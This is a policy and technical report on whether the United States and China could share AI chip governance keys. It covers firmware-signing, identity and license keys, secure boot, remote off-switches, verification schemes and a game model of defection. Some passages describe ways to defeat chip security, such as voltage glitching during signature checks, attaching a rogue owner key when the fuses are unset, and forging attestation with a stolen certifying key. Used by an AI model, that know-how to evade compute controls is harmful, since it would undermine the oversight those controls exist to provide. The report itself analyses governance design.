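# Whether the United States and China could jointly hold AI chip governance keys

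## What the keys are and what holding them jointly would mean

An AI chip governance key is a secret number whose holder can check or restrict how AI chips are used. The idea builds on an existing technique. A modern AI chip runs only low-level software that carries its maker's digital signature, which the maker needs a secret key to produce. Some researchers have proposed using such keys to verify or enforce international agreements on AI. Under joint holding, the United States and China would each control part of the authority to sign. Each government fears sabotage and espionage by the other, and China makes a growing share of its own chips, so it is far from obvious that joint holding could work.

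### Chips and their firmware

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of these chips sit in data centers. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a leading developer might use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for training. They say chips appeal to people who want to govern AI because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. Another reason is that a few companies dominate chip production, notably Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing.

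Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's own controllers. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from NIST, the American standards agency. The manufacturer can replace it through updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors besides the circuits that do the AI arithmetic. Some of these processors run a controller with access to the whole chip, including its memory. Whoever can change that controller's firmware may be able to change what the chip does with any job its owner gives it.

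### Signatures and the checks at start-up

A digital signature lets a chip check who approved a piece of firmware. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign an update, the signer runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and then uses the private key to compute a signature from that fingerprint. The chip hashes the file it receives and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the new fingerprint. If someone has altered the file, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives software updates as the everyday use of the method.

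The signature proves only that someone holding the private key approved the file. The file could still be harmful, and a thief with a stolen key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

Secure boot applies this test every time the chip starts. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of Nvidia GPU:

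1. When the power comes on, a small security processor starts from code in read-only memory, which no update can alter.
2. Software on the host computer sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware only if the check succeeds.
4. The firmware it has just started then authenticates and loads the chip's main control firmware.

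According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and hardware prevents anyone from modifying that firmware until the next reset.

An attacker could send a different public key along with a matching signature, so the chip needs a permanent record of which key to trust. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to the company's BlueField network processors, describes one solution. The factory burns a hash of the correct public key into fuses on the chip, and the start-up code checks any key it receives against that hash. Somebody therefore decides at the factory whose signatures the chip will accept. To share authority, two states would need both their public keys in the chip from the start, or the existing signer's approval for an update that added them.

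Physical attacks can also defeat secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can defend against this, for example by making the chip repeat important steps and compare the results, but a state with its own laboratories and unlimited access to the chips would be much harder to stop than a thief.

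Rollback protection addresses a different weakness, which is that signatures do not expire. If a maker finds a security hole in version 7 of its firmware and releases version 8, version 7 still carries a valid signature, and whoever controls the chip could reinstall it. Under the *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that develops open chip designs, the chip stores a minimum version number in fuses that it can burn but never restore, and it rejects any firmware below that minimum. If a chip running version 10 has a minimum of 7, its owner can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. The minimum can't be lowered, even if somebody raised it by mistake. Nvidia imposes a limit of this sort. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a customer who uses the company's security features with version 1.8.0 or later of its HGX Hopper firmware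 cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

In a governance scheme, an old version of the firmware might contain looser rules, so rollback protection would stop a state from reinstalling it to evade the current ones. But this protection would also create a smaller loophole. In their companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that a state could quietly delay an update until the other side had installed it. The other side could not return to the old version, so for a while only the late state could break the new rules.

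### Who holds the keys today

Chipmakers hold the private keys used to approve firmware updates. Petrie and Aarne describe the manufacturer's private key as the usual basis for updates on consumer devices, and Nvidia signs the firmware for its data center GPUs in the same way. A company that buys these GPUs outright still cannot approve a change to their firmware. The iPhone works similarly, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, uses it as its example of a device that accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Some chip firms also sell what CNAS calls operating licenses, which let them remotely switch off certain features of a chip after the sale.

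Any treaty would have to deal with the chipmaker's own key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the designer's "usual authority to sign firmware updates" as a problem for verification, and proposes key revocation, which makes chips stop accepting a particular key. Without revocation, adding an American and a Chinese government key to an Nvidia chip would leave a third key with an American company, and Beijing could reasonably count that as a second American key.

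Requiring two signatures on a chip's firmware is a familiar engineering idea. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for the security core of data center chips, supports checking two signatures on the same firmware. The manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the device owner's signature ensures that only updates the owner has authorized reach the device. However, the manufacturer and the owner both want the chip to work, which may not be true of two rival states.

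### Four ways for two states to divide the authority

Most of the detailed thinking about shared keys comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, containing a "guarantee processor" that reports on the chip's use or enforces agreed rules. The power to set those rules could go to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". Earlier, Sastry and colleagues suggested in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that several parties might share a metaphorical start switch for risky training runs. They compared it with permissive action links, the locks that require more than one authorized person to unlock a nuclear weapon.

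Petrie and Aarne give the update rule as a short program. The chip holds a list of *n* authorized signers and a required number *k*. It hashes the new firmware, checks the accompanying signatures, ignoring duplicates and any from signers not on the list, and installs the firmware once it finds *k* valid ones. Any *n* − *k* + 1 signers can therefore block an update by refusing to sign. If the signers are two states, *n* is 2 and *k* can only be 1 or 2.

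If *k* is 2, both states must sign. Aarne and Petrie prefer a version of this for changes to the rules, because no state could then impose a rule that favored itself or slip in a harmful update on its own signature. To make sure that everyone installs new rules, they would have each version of the firmware expire after, for example, three months, and chips without a new version would then lock down. But a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and let the other side's chips stop. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of signers extend the current version, perhaps three in a group of five states. With two states, a majority is both of them, so the choice is between keeping the veto and letting one state extend the old rules alone. That state could then do so for its own data centers, perhaps in secret, after both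 had agreed on stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, and that the device holding each state's private key could number everything it signs to prevent conflicting approvals. They leave the details of the numbering to further research.

If *k* is 1, either state may sign. This looks reckless for firmware, since each state could approve a version containing a backdoor, a hidden function that gives it secret access or control. It would still have to get that version onto the other's machines. The same setting is much more attractive for operating licenses, which are signed permissions that expire. Without a current license, a chip slows down or stops. Aarne and Petrie note that if a chip needs a license from only one of the major states, it can be disabled only if all of them refuse. A scheme could therefore require two signatures for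 new firmware and one for a license renewal.

The states could also divide the chips between them, with each signing for the other's. This extends an idea that Aarne and Petrie apply to the physical enclosure, in which each bloc builds the casing for the other's chips and so has a strong incentive to make it hard to get around. They judge the idea unworkable for the guarantee processor, because bloc A could exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict bloc B's chips in unexpected ways. The objection is stronger for signing keys, because the signer could restrict the other bloc's chips openly, without needing a flaw.

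The remaining possibility is that each state signs for the chips on its own soil and lets the other see what it signed. Aarne and Petrie discuss licenses issued by the government of the place where a chip operates. Adding visibility would give the rival something like a verification-only key, which can check a chip's reports but cannot change or stop the chip. Neither side could sabotage the other through its signature, but the rival might not see everything that was signed. A state can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving it did not sign one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. A government could publish a record that looks complete and keep a second one. It could also claim that some chips had gone missing, although Aarne and Petrie suggest that verifiably refusing licenses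 to missing chips would restore some confidence.

The practical differences are easiest to see with a single governed chip in a Chinese data center when its permission to run expires and needs renewal.

| Arrangement | Who can approve new firmware for the chip | Who can stop it by refusing to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Both states must sign | The two states together | Either state |
| Either state may sign | Either state | Only the two states together |
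| Each signs for the rival's chips | The United States | The United States |
| Each signs for its own soil, in view of the other | China | China |

### Obstacles and evidence

Four obstacles apply to all of these arrangements, to varying degrees. Each state has reason to fear that the other will use an update, or a hidden function in the signing system, to spy on its data centers or shut them down. China can build chips that do not recognize the shared keys, so the keys would have no effect on them. Either state may be tempted to defect, using chips outside the scheme to gain a lead before the other can respond. Domestic politicians may also refuse to give a rival any authority over their country's computers. In April 2026, for example, the US Congress was considering a Chip Security Act meant to keep American chips from reaching China illegally, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls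 are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

No government has adopted a scheme of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, rates multiparty cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and reports that no prototype exists. It lists basic open questions, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers and what should happen when a signer does not respond. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling on sovereignty grounds, regardless of how it is engineered, and finds that proposals to spread that power among several governments exist only in outline.

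The evidence is therefore indirect. Design analyses and game models can show which arrangements would work in theory, given assumptions about what each state wants. Laboratory tests help show whether an inspector could find a kill switch or backdoor in a rival's hardware, and chip counts help estimate how much computing power the keys would cover. The two governments' laws, policies and conduct indicate what each has been willing to accept from the other so far. The closest historical cases are arms inspections in which inspectors had to rely on a rival's equipment, and the 2015 agreement between Washington and Beijing on cyber espionage, but the United States and China did not share control of a working machine in either.

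## What each kind of key lets its holder do

An agreement between two states to share "the keys" to an AI chip could cover any of three different powers. One key lets its holder certify that a chip is genuine, so that others can believe its reports. Another lets its holder approve the chip's firmware, and a third would let its holder sign the licenses that allow the chip to keep running. The table shows roughly what a hostile state could do to its rival's chips with each key if it held that key alone.

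| Key | What the holder could learn | What it could forge | What it could block or disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-certifying key | Little directly, though a fake chip might receive data meant for a real one | Reports from chips that do not exist | Trust in a real chip's reports, while the chip itself keeps running |
| Firmware-signing key | Anything the chip's controllers can reach, if the firmware has a way to send it out | Reports about the chip's work | Updates, by refusing to sign them, or the whole chip, by signing harmful firmware |
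| License-signing key | Roughly how many chips are running, and when | Permission for smuggled or undeclared chips | The chip, once its current license runs out |

### Certifying a chip's identity

Attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of what it is running, is useful only if the recipient knows the report came from a real chip. In Caliptra, the open design for a chip's security core, each chip derives its own identity key from a secret it receives at the factory. The private half of this key never leaves the chip. The chipmaker signs a certificate for the public half with a separate certifying key.

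The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification gives a worked example in which engineers have found a dangerous flaw in version B of the firmware, while versions A and C seem sound. A remote verifier wants to know whether a chip has run version B at any point since it was last switched on.

1. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used only once. This prevents anyone from answering with a recording of an old report.
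2. The chip consults the measurements it has been making since it started. Each time it loads firmware, the code already running takes a hash of the new code. One register holds the hash of the current version. Another register combines each new hash with its own previous contents and hashes the result, so the sequence A, B, C leaves a different number from the sequence A, C.
3. The chip signs the nonce and returns it with a log of the versions it has loaded and a chain of certificates that leads back to the chipmaker. The certificates contain the measurements.
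4. The verifier checks the certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It then replays the log to see whether it produces the number in the second register. If version B ever ran, it could not have removed its trace from that number.

The two states would need to negotiate the list of approved hashes. A hash identifies a piece of firmware without revealing what the firmware does, so both states would want to read the code and confirm for themselves that it produces the listed hash.

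A thief with the chipmaker's certifying key could sign a certificate for an imaginary chip, and an ordinary computer could then impersonate that chip and answer every challenge with approved values. A state under inspection could use the key to appear to have a thousand idle chips while its real ones trained a forbidden model. An inspecting state with the key could produce an authentic-looking report of a violation that never happened, or revoke the certificates of compliant chips. None of this would stop a chip from working, unless its license depended on its reports.

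CHIPS Alliance also warns that an attacker in the supply chain could get their own key certified in place of the chip's. As a partial defense, an owner can burn another secret into the chip after delivery and then trust only the identity derived from it. This helps an owner who fears impostors in its own data center, but it helps a foreign inspector much less, because the owner is the party that might cheat. Two states would be better protected if both endorsed each chip's identity at the factory. Caliptra already lets an owner add its own endorsement to the maker's. A state that withheld its endorsement could hold up new chips without affecting any already in use.

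### Approving firmware

The firmware key is far more dangerous to share. Its holder could approve firmware that copies an AI model out of the chip's memory, miscounts the chip's work or shuts the chip down on a chosen date. The holder would still need to get that firmware onto the chip. A Chinese operator who distrusted an American update could choose not to install it, as long as the old version kept working.

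Requiring the owner's signature as well as the chipmaker's turns that option into a technical barrier. CHIPS Alliance already requires both signatures on the security core's firmware in version 2.1 of its Caliptra specification. At start-up, the chip checks the chipmaker's public keys against its fuses and then checks both signatures.

The specification requires signatures from both the chipmaker and the owner, but the second signature ties the chip to a particular owner only if someone has burned that owner's key into the chip's fuses, and this step is optional. The chip takes the owner's public key from the firmware package itself, so if the fuses are not set, anyone with a package signed by the chipmaker can attach their own key, sign with it and pass the check. The chip includes the owner key in its reports, so an outsider could at least see whose key it was. The two-signature rule applies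 to the security core's firmware, and how much control the core has over the rest of the chip depends on how the chipmaker builds it in.

If an American chipmaker and a Chinese owner both used this feature, they would come close to jointly holding the firmware key. Neither could change the security core's firmware alone. If they never agreed on another update, the chip would keep running the last one, because the start-up checks cover keys, signatures, hashes and version numbers, but not the date.

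Beijing might still object to the design's origins. Four American companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) make up Caliptra's technical committee, which settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to a CHIPS Alliance presentation. The code is open, and anyone may use the design or contribute to it. CHIPS Alliance's 2.0 specification lists commitments to build Caliptra into Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips. But the 2.1 specification does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip's package. That may be reasonable for a cloud company worried about thieves, but a state could open as many of its own chips as it wanted.

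### Whether verification-only keys are safe to share

Checking a signature takes only a public key, which the chipmaker could publish without giving anyone power over the chip, so a verification-only key seems at first to carry no risk. Aarne and Petrie write that a chip's user would always know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse. They conclude that an agreement based on verification would not significantly increase a government's ability to abuse its power.

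However, the chip's reports come from firmware, and whoever signs the firmware can make it report falsely. In the Caliptra specification's example, once the verifier knows that version A or C is running, it presumes that this version reports the register's value accurately. If the signer had hidden a false-reporting routine in version C, the chip would produce false reports with valid signatures.

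The signer's freedom is limited because code that is already running records the hash of each new piece of firmware. The first code to run is permanent, and no update can alter it. If the signer swapped in a dishonest version after the two states had agreed on their list, its hash would not be on the list. The dishonest part would have to be in a version that the verifier had already approved, or in the permanent code or the circuits underneath. A state relying on reports should therefore want to examine and approve the reporting firmware, even if the agreement gives nobody the power to stop a chip. A state that received only the public key would be trusting whoever signed the firmware, which today means the chipmaker.

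Reports can also reveal secrets. A list of firmware versions shows a rival's hackers which machines still have a known security hole, and a detailed log of a training run could show how a company builds its models. To limit such leaks, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, that both sides read a test program in advance. The chip would then run the program in a protected area and release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most a thousand bits, far too few to copy a large model. But even one answer could be sensitive if it showed whether a data center did military work.

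The protected area relies on chip features called confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used these features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of confidential computing, so chips from both countries might be able to produce this sort of report. It is harder to say whether the rival would believe a report from a chip it had not made.

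### Signing licenses

Licenses are meant to stop chips from running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes them among the tools for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training runs.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how the chip's side of such a system could work. The design, published in September 2025, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and performs it only while it has permission. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. One renewal would go as follows:

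1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random nonce 128 bits long.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a license for each nonce.
4. The controller returns each license to the right block. The block checks that the license matches its nonce and that the signature matches a public key built permanently into its circuits.
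5. If the checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero the block stops working.

The authorizer therefore disables a chip by doing nothing. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip hidden in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The blocks would take up very little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors at four per gate, and it makes up most of the block. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie also calculates the risk of a nonce repeating, which would let an attacker reuse an old license. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licenses.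 Even then, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is around 1 in 10²⁵.

Those figures mean the authorizer would sign 20 billion licenses a day, or about 230,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many nonces. No official could consider each request, so under joint holding each government would probably run machines that signed automatically under agreed conditions, and veto licenses by changing the conditions or turning the machines off.

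A license in this design only adds to a counter, so its signer can't use it to read the chip's data or alter the results. License requests might reveal how many chips were active, and perhaps when they restarted, since a restart resets every allowance to zero. The main danger is that the signer refuses to issue licenses, or that somebody steals or destroys the key. A thief could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing. If every copy of the key were lost, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

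Joint holding makes the problem of lost keys worse. If every license needs both states' signatures, losing either state's key would permanently disable the chips, and a government could destroy its own key on purpose. Backups would not prevent this if the same government held them all. Because the public keys are part of the circuits, the two states could not replace a lost key on existing chips. They would also have to decide before production began whether a license needs one signature or two.

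Petrie's design is mainly meant to guard against a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. A state with physical access to the chips is harder to defend against. The design leaves open who should authorize the chips' use. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which considers similar licenses for AI agents, treats this as the central question. In its model, whoever holds the license-signing key is the governing authority, so custody of the key is "not an implementation detail".

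### When a second signature becomes a veto

The effect of a two-signature rule depends on what the chip does when a signature is missing. Suppose a governed chip in Shanghai is running version 12 of its firmware. Washington proposes version 13, Beijing suspects a backdoor and refuses to sign, and the chip goes on running version 12. The rule has protected Beijing from sabotage, and the data center keeps working, though the refusal might leave a security hole open on both countries' chips that version 13 would have fixed.

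Now suppose that the same chip needs a new license by April 1 and that both states must sign it. The requirement for both signatures, which kept an American backdoor out of the chip, now lets the United States turn the chip off by refusing to sign.

If either state can sign the license alone, neither can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, but the license also loses most of its force. Beijing could renew the license of any chip, including one used to break the agreement. The license could still stop a smuggler, or a company that both governments wanted to stop, but it could not restrain either government. When two states have equal rights, a state that can stop the other's violations can also sabotage its data centers, and changing the number of required signatures does not change that.

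If firmware expires, refusing to sign an update has the same effect as refusing to renew a license. For example, if version 12 expires on March 31 and version 13 hasn't been signed, the chips stop working. The chip's owner also can't leave a suspicious update uninstalled without losing the use of the chip. However, an authority can deny a license to a single data center, whereas firmware that both countries use also expires on the refusing state's own governed chips. This deters refusal somewhat, though less for a state with plenty of ungoverned chips.

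Aarne and Petrie discuss other ways to soften the effect of expiry besides letting some signers extend the current version. An expired chip could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that allowed small groups of chips to compute freely and let approved models keep running. A hospital could then go on using its AI systems while large-scale research stopped. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. They also consider accepting the veto, at least for chips used in AI research, on the grounds that such research could affect everyone and should have every major party's consent. The United States and China might each accept that argument more readily for the other's research than for their own.

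The states could also do without expiry. Owners would report which version they were running, and the other state would threaten to retaliate if they fell behind. That would remove the veto, but the agreement would then depend on the reports and on neither state being able to claim it had lost many chips.

### Verification, automatic rules and discretion

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between verification-only agreements, agreements whose rules are built into the chips, and powers that an authority uses at its discretion. All three could run on flexHEGs, which have guarantee processors and protective enclosures. But they would work very differently if, for example, the United States and China agreed that nobody should train a model with more than a certain amount of computation unless it had passed a safety test.

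In an agreement based on verification, the guarantee processors would count the operations and sign a report, so neither state would need a key that could stop a chip. A data center that went over the limit would keep running, but the other state would find out and decide how to respond, perhaps by abandoning its own commitments.

With a built-in ruleset, the chips would stop at the limit. A government that changed its mind could not rewrite the rule on its own, which makes the commitment more durable but turns the firmware key into an enforcement key. The rule also has to be something a chip can check. Aarne and Petrie point out that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which the chip cannot detect. They suggest combining a few automatic prohibitions with reports on everything else.

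Discretionary enforcement would let an authority restrict particular users' chips, for instance by refusing a license to one device. One version that leaves less room for abuse is region locking, in which a chip shuts down unless it can show it is close enough to an approved "landmark" server. The owner of the servers could therefore choose where chips worked but could not single out an individual machine.

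Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be the most stable basis for an agreement, partly because both sides could leave it quickly if one cheated. Verification also requires less of the hardware. In their technical report, they say the enclosure need only show evidence of tampering for verification, but for enforcement it would have to disable the AI chip permanently before an intruder could get around the rules. This creates another route for sabotage, because an agent who could set off the tamper response would be able to permanently disable the chip without any key. Petrie and Aarne ask for false alarms to be rare, but making accidental ones rare would not necessarily prevent deliberate ones.

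Ansari compares flexHEGs with Petrie's scattered blocks. The blocks are harder to defeat because there are many of them, but each is physically exposed on the chip. The flexHEG enclosure gives engineers one boundary to defend, which is easier to harden but leaves a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all the data entering and leaving it. Ansari says both designs still need research and lack working prototypes.

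Two blocs that could not agree on a single guarantee processor might each supply one. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes all data through both processors and locks if their outputs differ, so that each processor would block a backdoor in the other. They estimate that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted. But if either bloc could make its processor give a wrong answer on command, it could stop the chip, so the double processor has the same weakness as the double signature on licenses. If the device were used for verification, it could report the mismatch and keep running instead of locking.

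Most designers have combined verification and enforcement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the measures in eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include verification features on the chip, and all of those except *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also include kill switches, licensing through firmware, or both.

### Seeing licenses without being able to refuse them

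Baker and colleagues describe a way to use licenses without giving a rival the power to withhold them. It is a more concrete version of the arrangement in which each state signs for chips on its own territory while the other watches. China, for example, would set aside a small number of known chips that could approve license requests from its data centers. The United States would monitor everything that went in and out of those chips, either through a device on the network cable or by controlling physical access. China would grant the licenses and the United States would know about them, which Baker and colleagues call "visibility but not veto power".

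The benefit is that even a secret data center would need licenses, and its chips would stop unless it requested them over a monitored connection. The United States could not switch off a Chinese data center by refusing to sign.

The United States might still try to sabotage the approving chips, which would cut off licenses to all of China. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spare approving chips in highly secure places, where the other side could verify that they were in storage. The scheme also depends on the private key existing nowhere else. If China had kept a copy when it created the key, it could license hidden chips without using the monitored connection. Both states would therefore have to be confident about how the key was made and how the chips holding it were designed. The same would apply to approving chips on American soil, monitored by China.

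### Monitoring devices outside the chip

Chip identities, firmware checks and licenses mostly rely on security features inside the AI chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and forthcoming chips are good enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and secure start-up technologies. Chip companies also have commercial reasons to favor speed and early release over security. Some mistakes cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

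Their alternative is to put the monitoring in separate devices, which engineers can design for security from the start and attach to existing chips. They count flexHEGs as one version of this approach. Suppose a state declares that a cluster spent last week training a particular model. A network tap has recorded a random sample of the data that passed between the servers, and power meters have recorded the electricity they used. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared training on separate computers and check whether they get roughly the same results. They also compare the electricity used with what the job should have needed, because a large surplus suggests that the cluster was also doing something else.

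The separate computers show how two rivals can divide control without sharing a key. The inspecting state is most worried about whether it can trust the answers it gets, so it supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected state controls what leaves the room because it is most worried about protecting its secrets.

Taps and meters could hide tools for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend simple, open designs that both states examine and use in identical form. The inspected state would scan the devices and take apart a random sample. It could also keep them off the internet, making it hard for the other side to secretly collect their data or send a command to many of them at once. A power meter used this way gives its owner much less opportunity for harm than a firmware key. A meter is also far simpler to examine than an AI chip, though an examination might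 still miss something.

These methods are less precise because inspectors would have to infer what a chip did from the data on its cables and its electricity use. Baker and colleagues say the methods suit situations in which a small undeclared share of computing would not matter much, but such a share will matter more as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. The best taps would require changes to networking hardware that manufacturers keep secret or package with the AI chip, and taps are of little use on encrypted data unless the owner hands over the decryption key. Close monitoring might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

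An outside device doesn't require the chip to recognize anyone's key, which is its main advantage when the United States and China each make some of their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that such devices might cover chips with no suitable security features, but they consider it an open question whether the methods would work in every case.

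## Game models of cheating on a shared-key agreement

Even if the keys worked exactly as designed, either state might decide it would do better by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when. Aarne and Petrie's report on flexHEG agreements includes a small game-theoretic model of two rival states. The model doesn't include keys and cannot predict what Washington and Beijing would do, but it helps show which quantities matter and how shared keys might change them.

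### When cheating pays

Each state either keeps to the agreement or defects, which means secretly breaking it to get ahead in AI. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and both race. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that holds, with the balance of power roughly as it is now. Aarne and Petrie set this at 1 and measure everything else against it.
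- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning that a state gains a decisive technological lead and avoids catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, the state values winning twice as highly as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war between them or the loss of control over AI systems. Both states then get 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to defect.

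A state that loses the race also gets 0. A defector therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P(doom), and the defector then wins, which has a probability of P(W|D). Multiplying these by the value of winning gives the expected value of defecting. Cooperation holds if this is less than the 1 that a state gets by staying in the agreement:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

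Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still cooperate.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | Cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable. A state would need odds of winning of about 3 to 1 before cheating made sense, and they think a good verification system would probably catch a cheater before it reached those odds. In the second row, two evenly matched states each start with a 0.5 chance of winning, so a head start worth only six percentage points would be enough to break the agreement. In the third row, a greater fear of catastrophe offsets the larger prize.

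If P(doom) is high enough, even certain victory isn't worth the risk. The threshold from the inequality is P(doom) = 1 − 1/U(W), which is a third when U(W) is 1.5 and a half when it is 2. Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2. They admit that this result is unrealistic, because a state sure of winning could slow down and take more care until the risk was acceptable.

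Both inputs are guesses, and neither measures what American or Chinese leaders believe. According to Aarne and Petrie, winning might be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they held, and close to 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they had, so they use 1.5 as a compromise. For the risk, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the survey allowed for countries coordinating and because respondents probably left out wars.

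Even if the condition is met, two states that distrust each other could still end up racing when both would prefer the agreement. The situation is then a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects.

### Why verification might be more stable than enforcement

The model helps explain why Aarne and Petrie prefer verification to automatic enforcement. A state that catches its rival breaking a verification agreement can immediately start using all its own chips, which keeps P(W|D) fairly close to 0.5. Under automatic enforcement, a state might secretly bypass the controls, perhaps through a firmware flaw it can exploit on huge numbers of chips at once. Its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the rival might need a long time to remove the restrictions.

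One argument for enforcing the rules, rather than only verifying compliance, is that verification leaves both states with large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch those chips overnight to the prohibited training methods, and the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous. Enforcement would slow that race. Aarne and Petrie reply that the danger of such a race might discourage defection, since cheating becomes less attractive as the probability of AI catastrophe rises. They accept that enforcement would be more stable if a short burst of cheating could bring a decisive advantage. With nearly continuous verification, however, cheating might have to produce that advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

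Joint holding strengthens the argument against enforcement. Suppose that both states must sign any change to the rules and that China discovers the United States training a forbidden model on chips outside the agreement. China would want to lift the limits on its own governed chips, but it would need an American signature. The United States could refuse, keep its lead for longer, and use the extra time to work more carefully, which would raise P(W|D) and lower P(doom).

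As an example with invented numbers, let U(W) be 1.5. Under verification, a first defector might have a 70% chance of winning and face a 10% risk of catastrophe, which makes defection worth 0.95, slightly less than cooperation. If the two-signature rule raised the chance of winning to 85% and reduced the risk to 5%, defection would be worth 1.21, more than cooperation. Letting either state lift the limits alone would remove this added incentive to defect but, as with licenses, would leave neither government bound.

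### Chips outside the agreement

A reserve of ungoverned chips raises P(W|D) under any of these arrangements, because the defector can start work before anyone notices and without touching the chips that report on it. Suppose a state without a reserve would have a 55% chance of winning after defecting first, and a reserve would raise this to 70%. The agreement would still hold with the values in the table's first row, but not with those in the second. If Beijing believes that Washington has a reserve, it has reason to defect first, even if the reserve doesn't exist.

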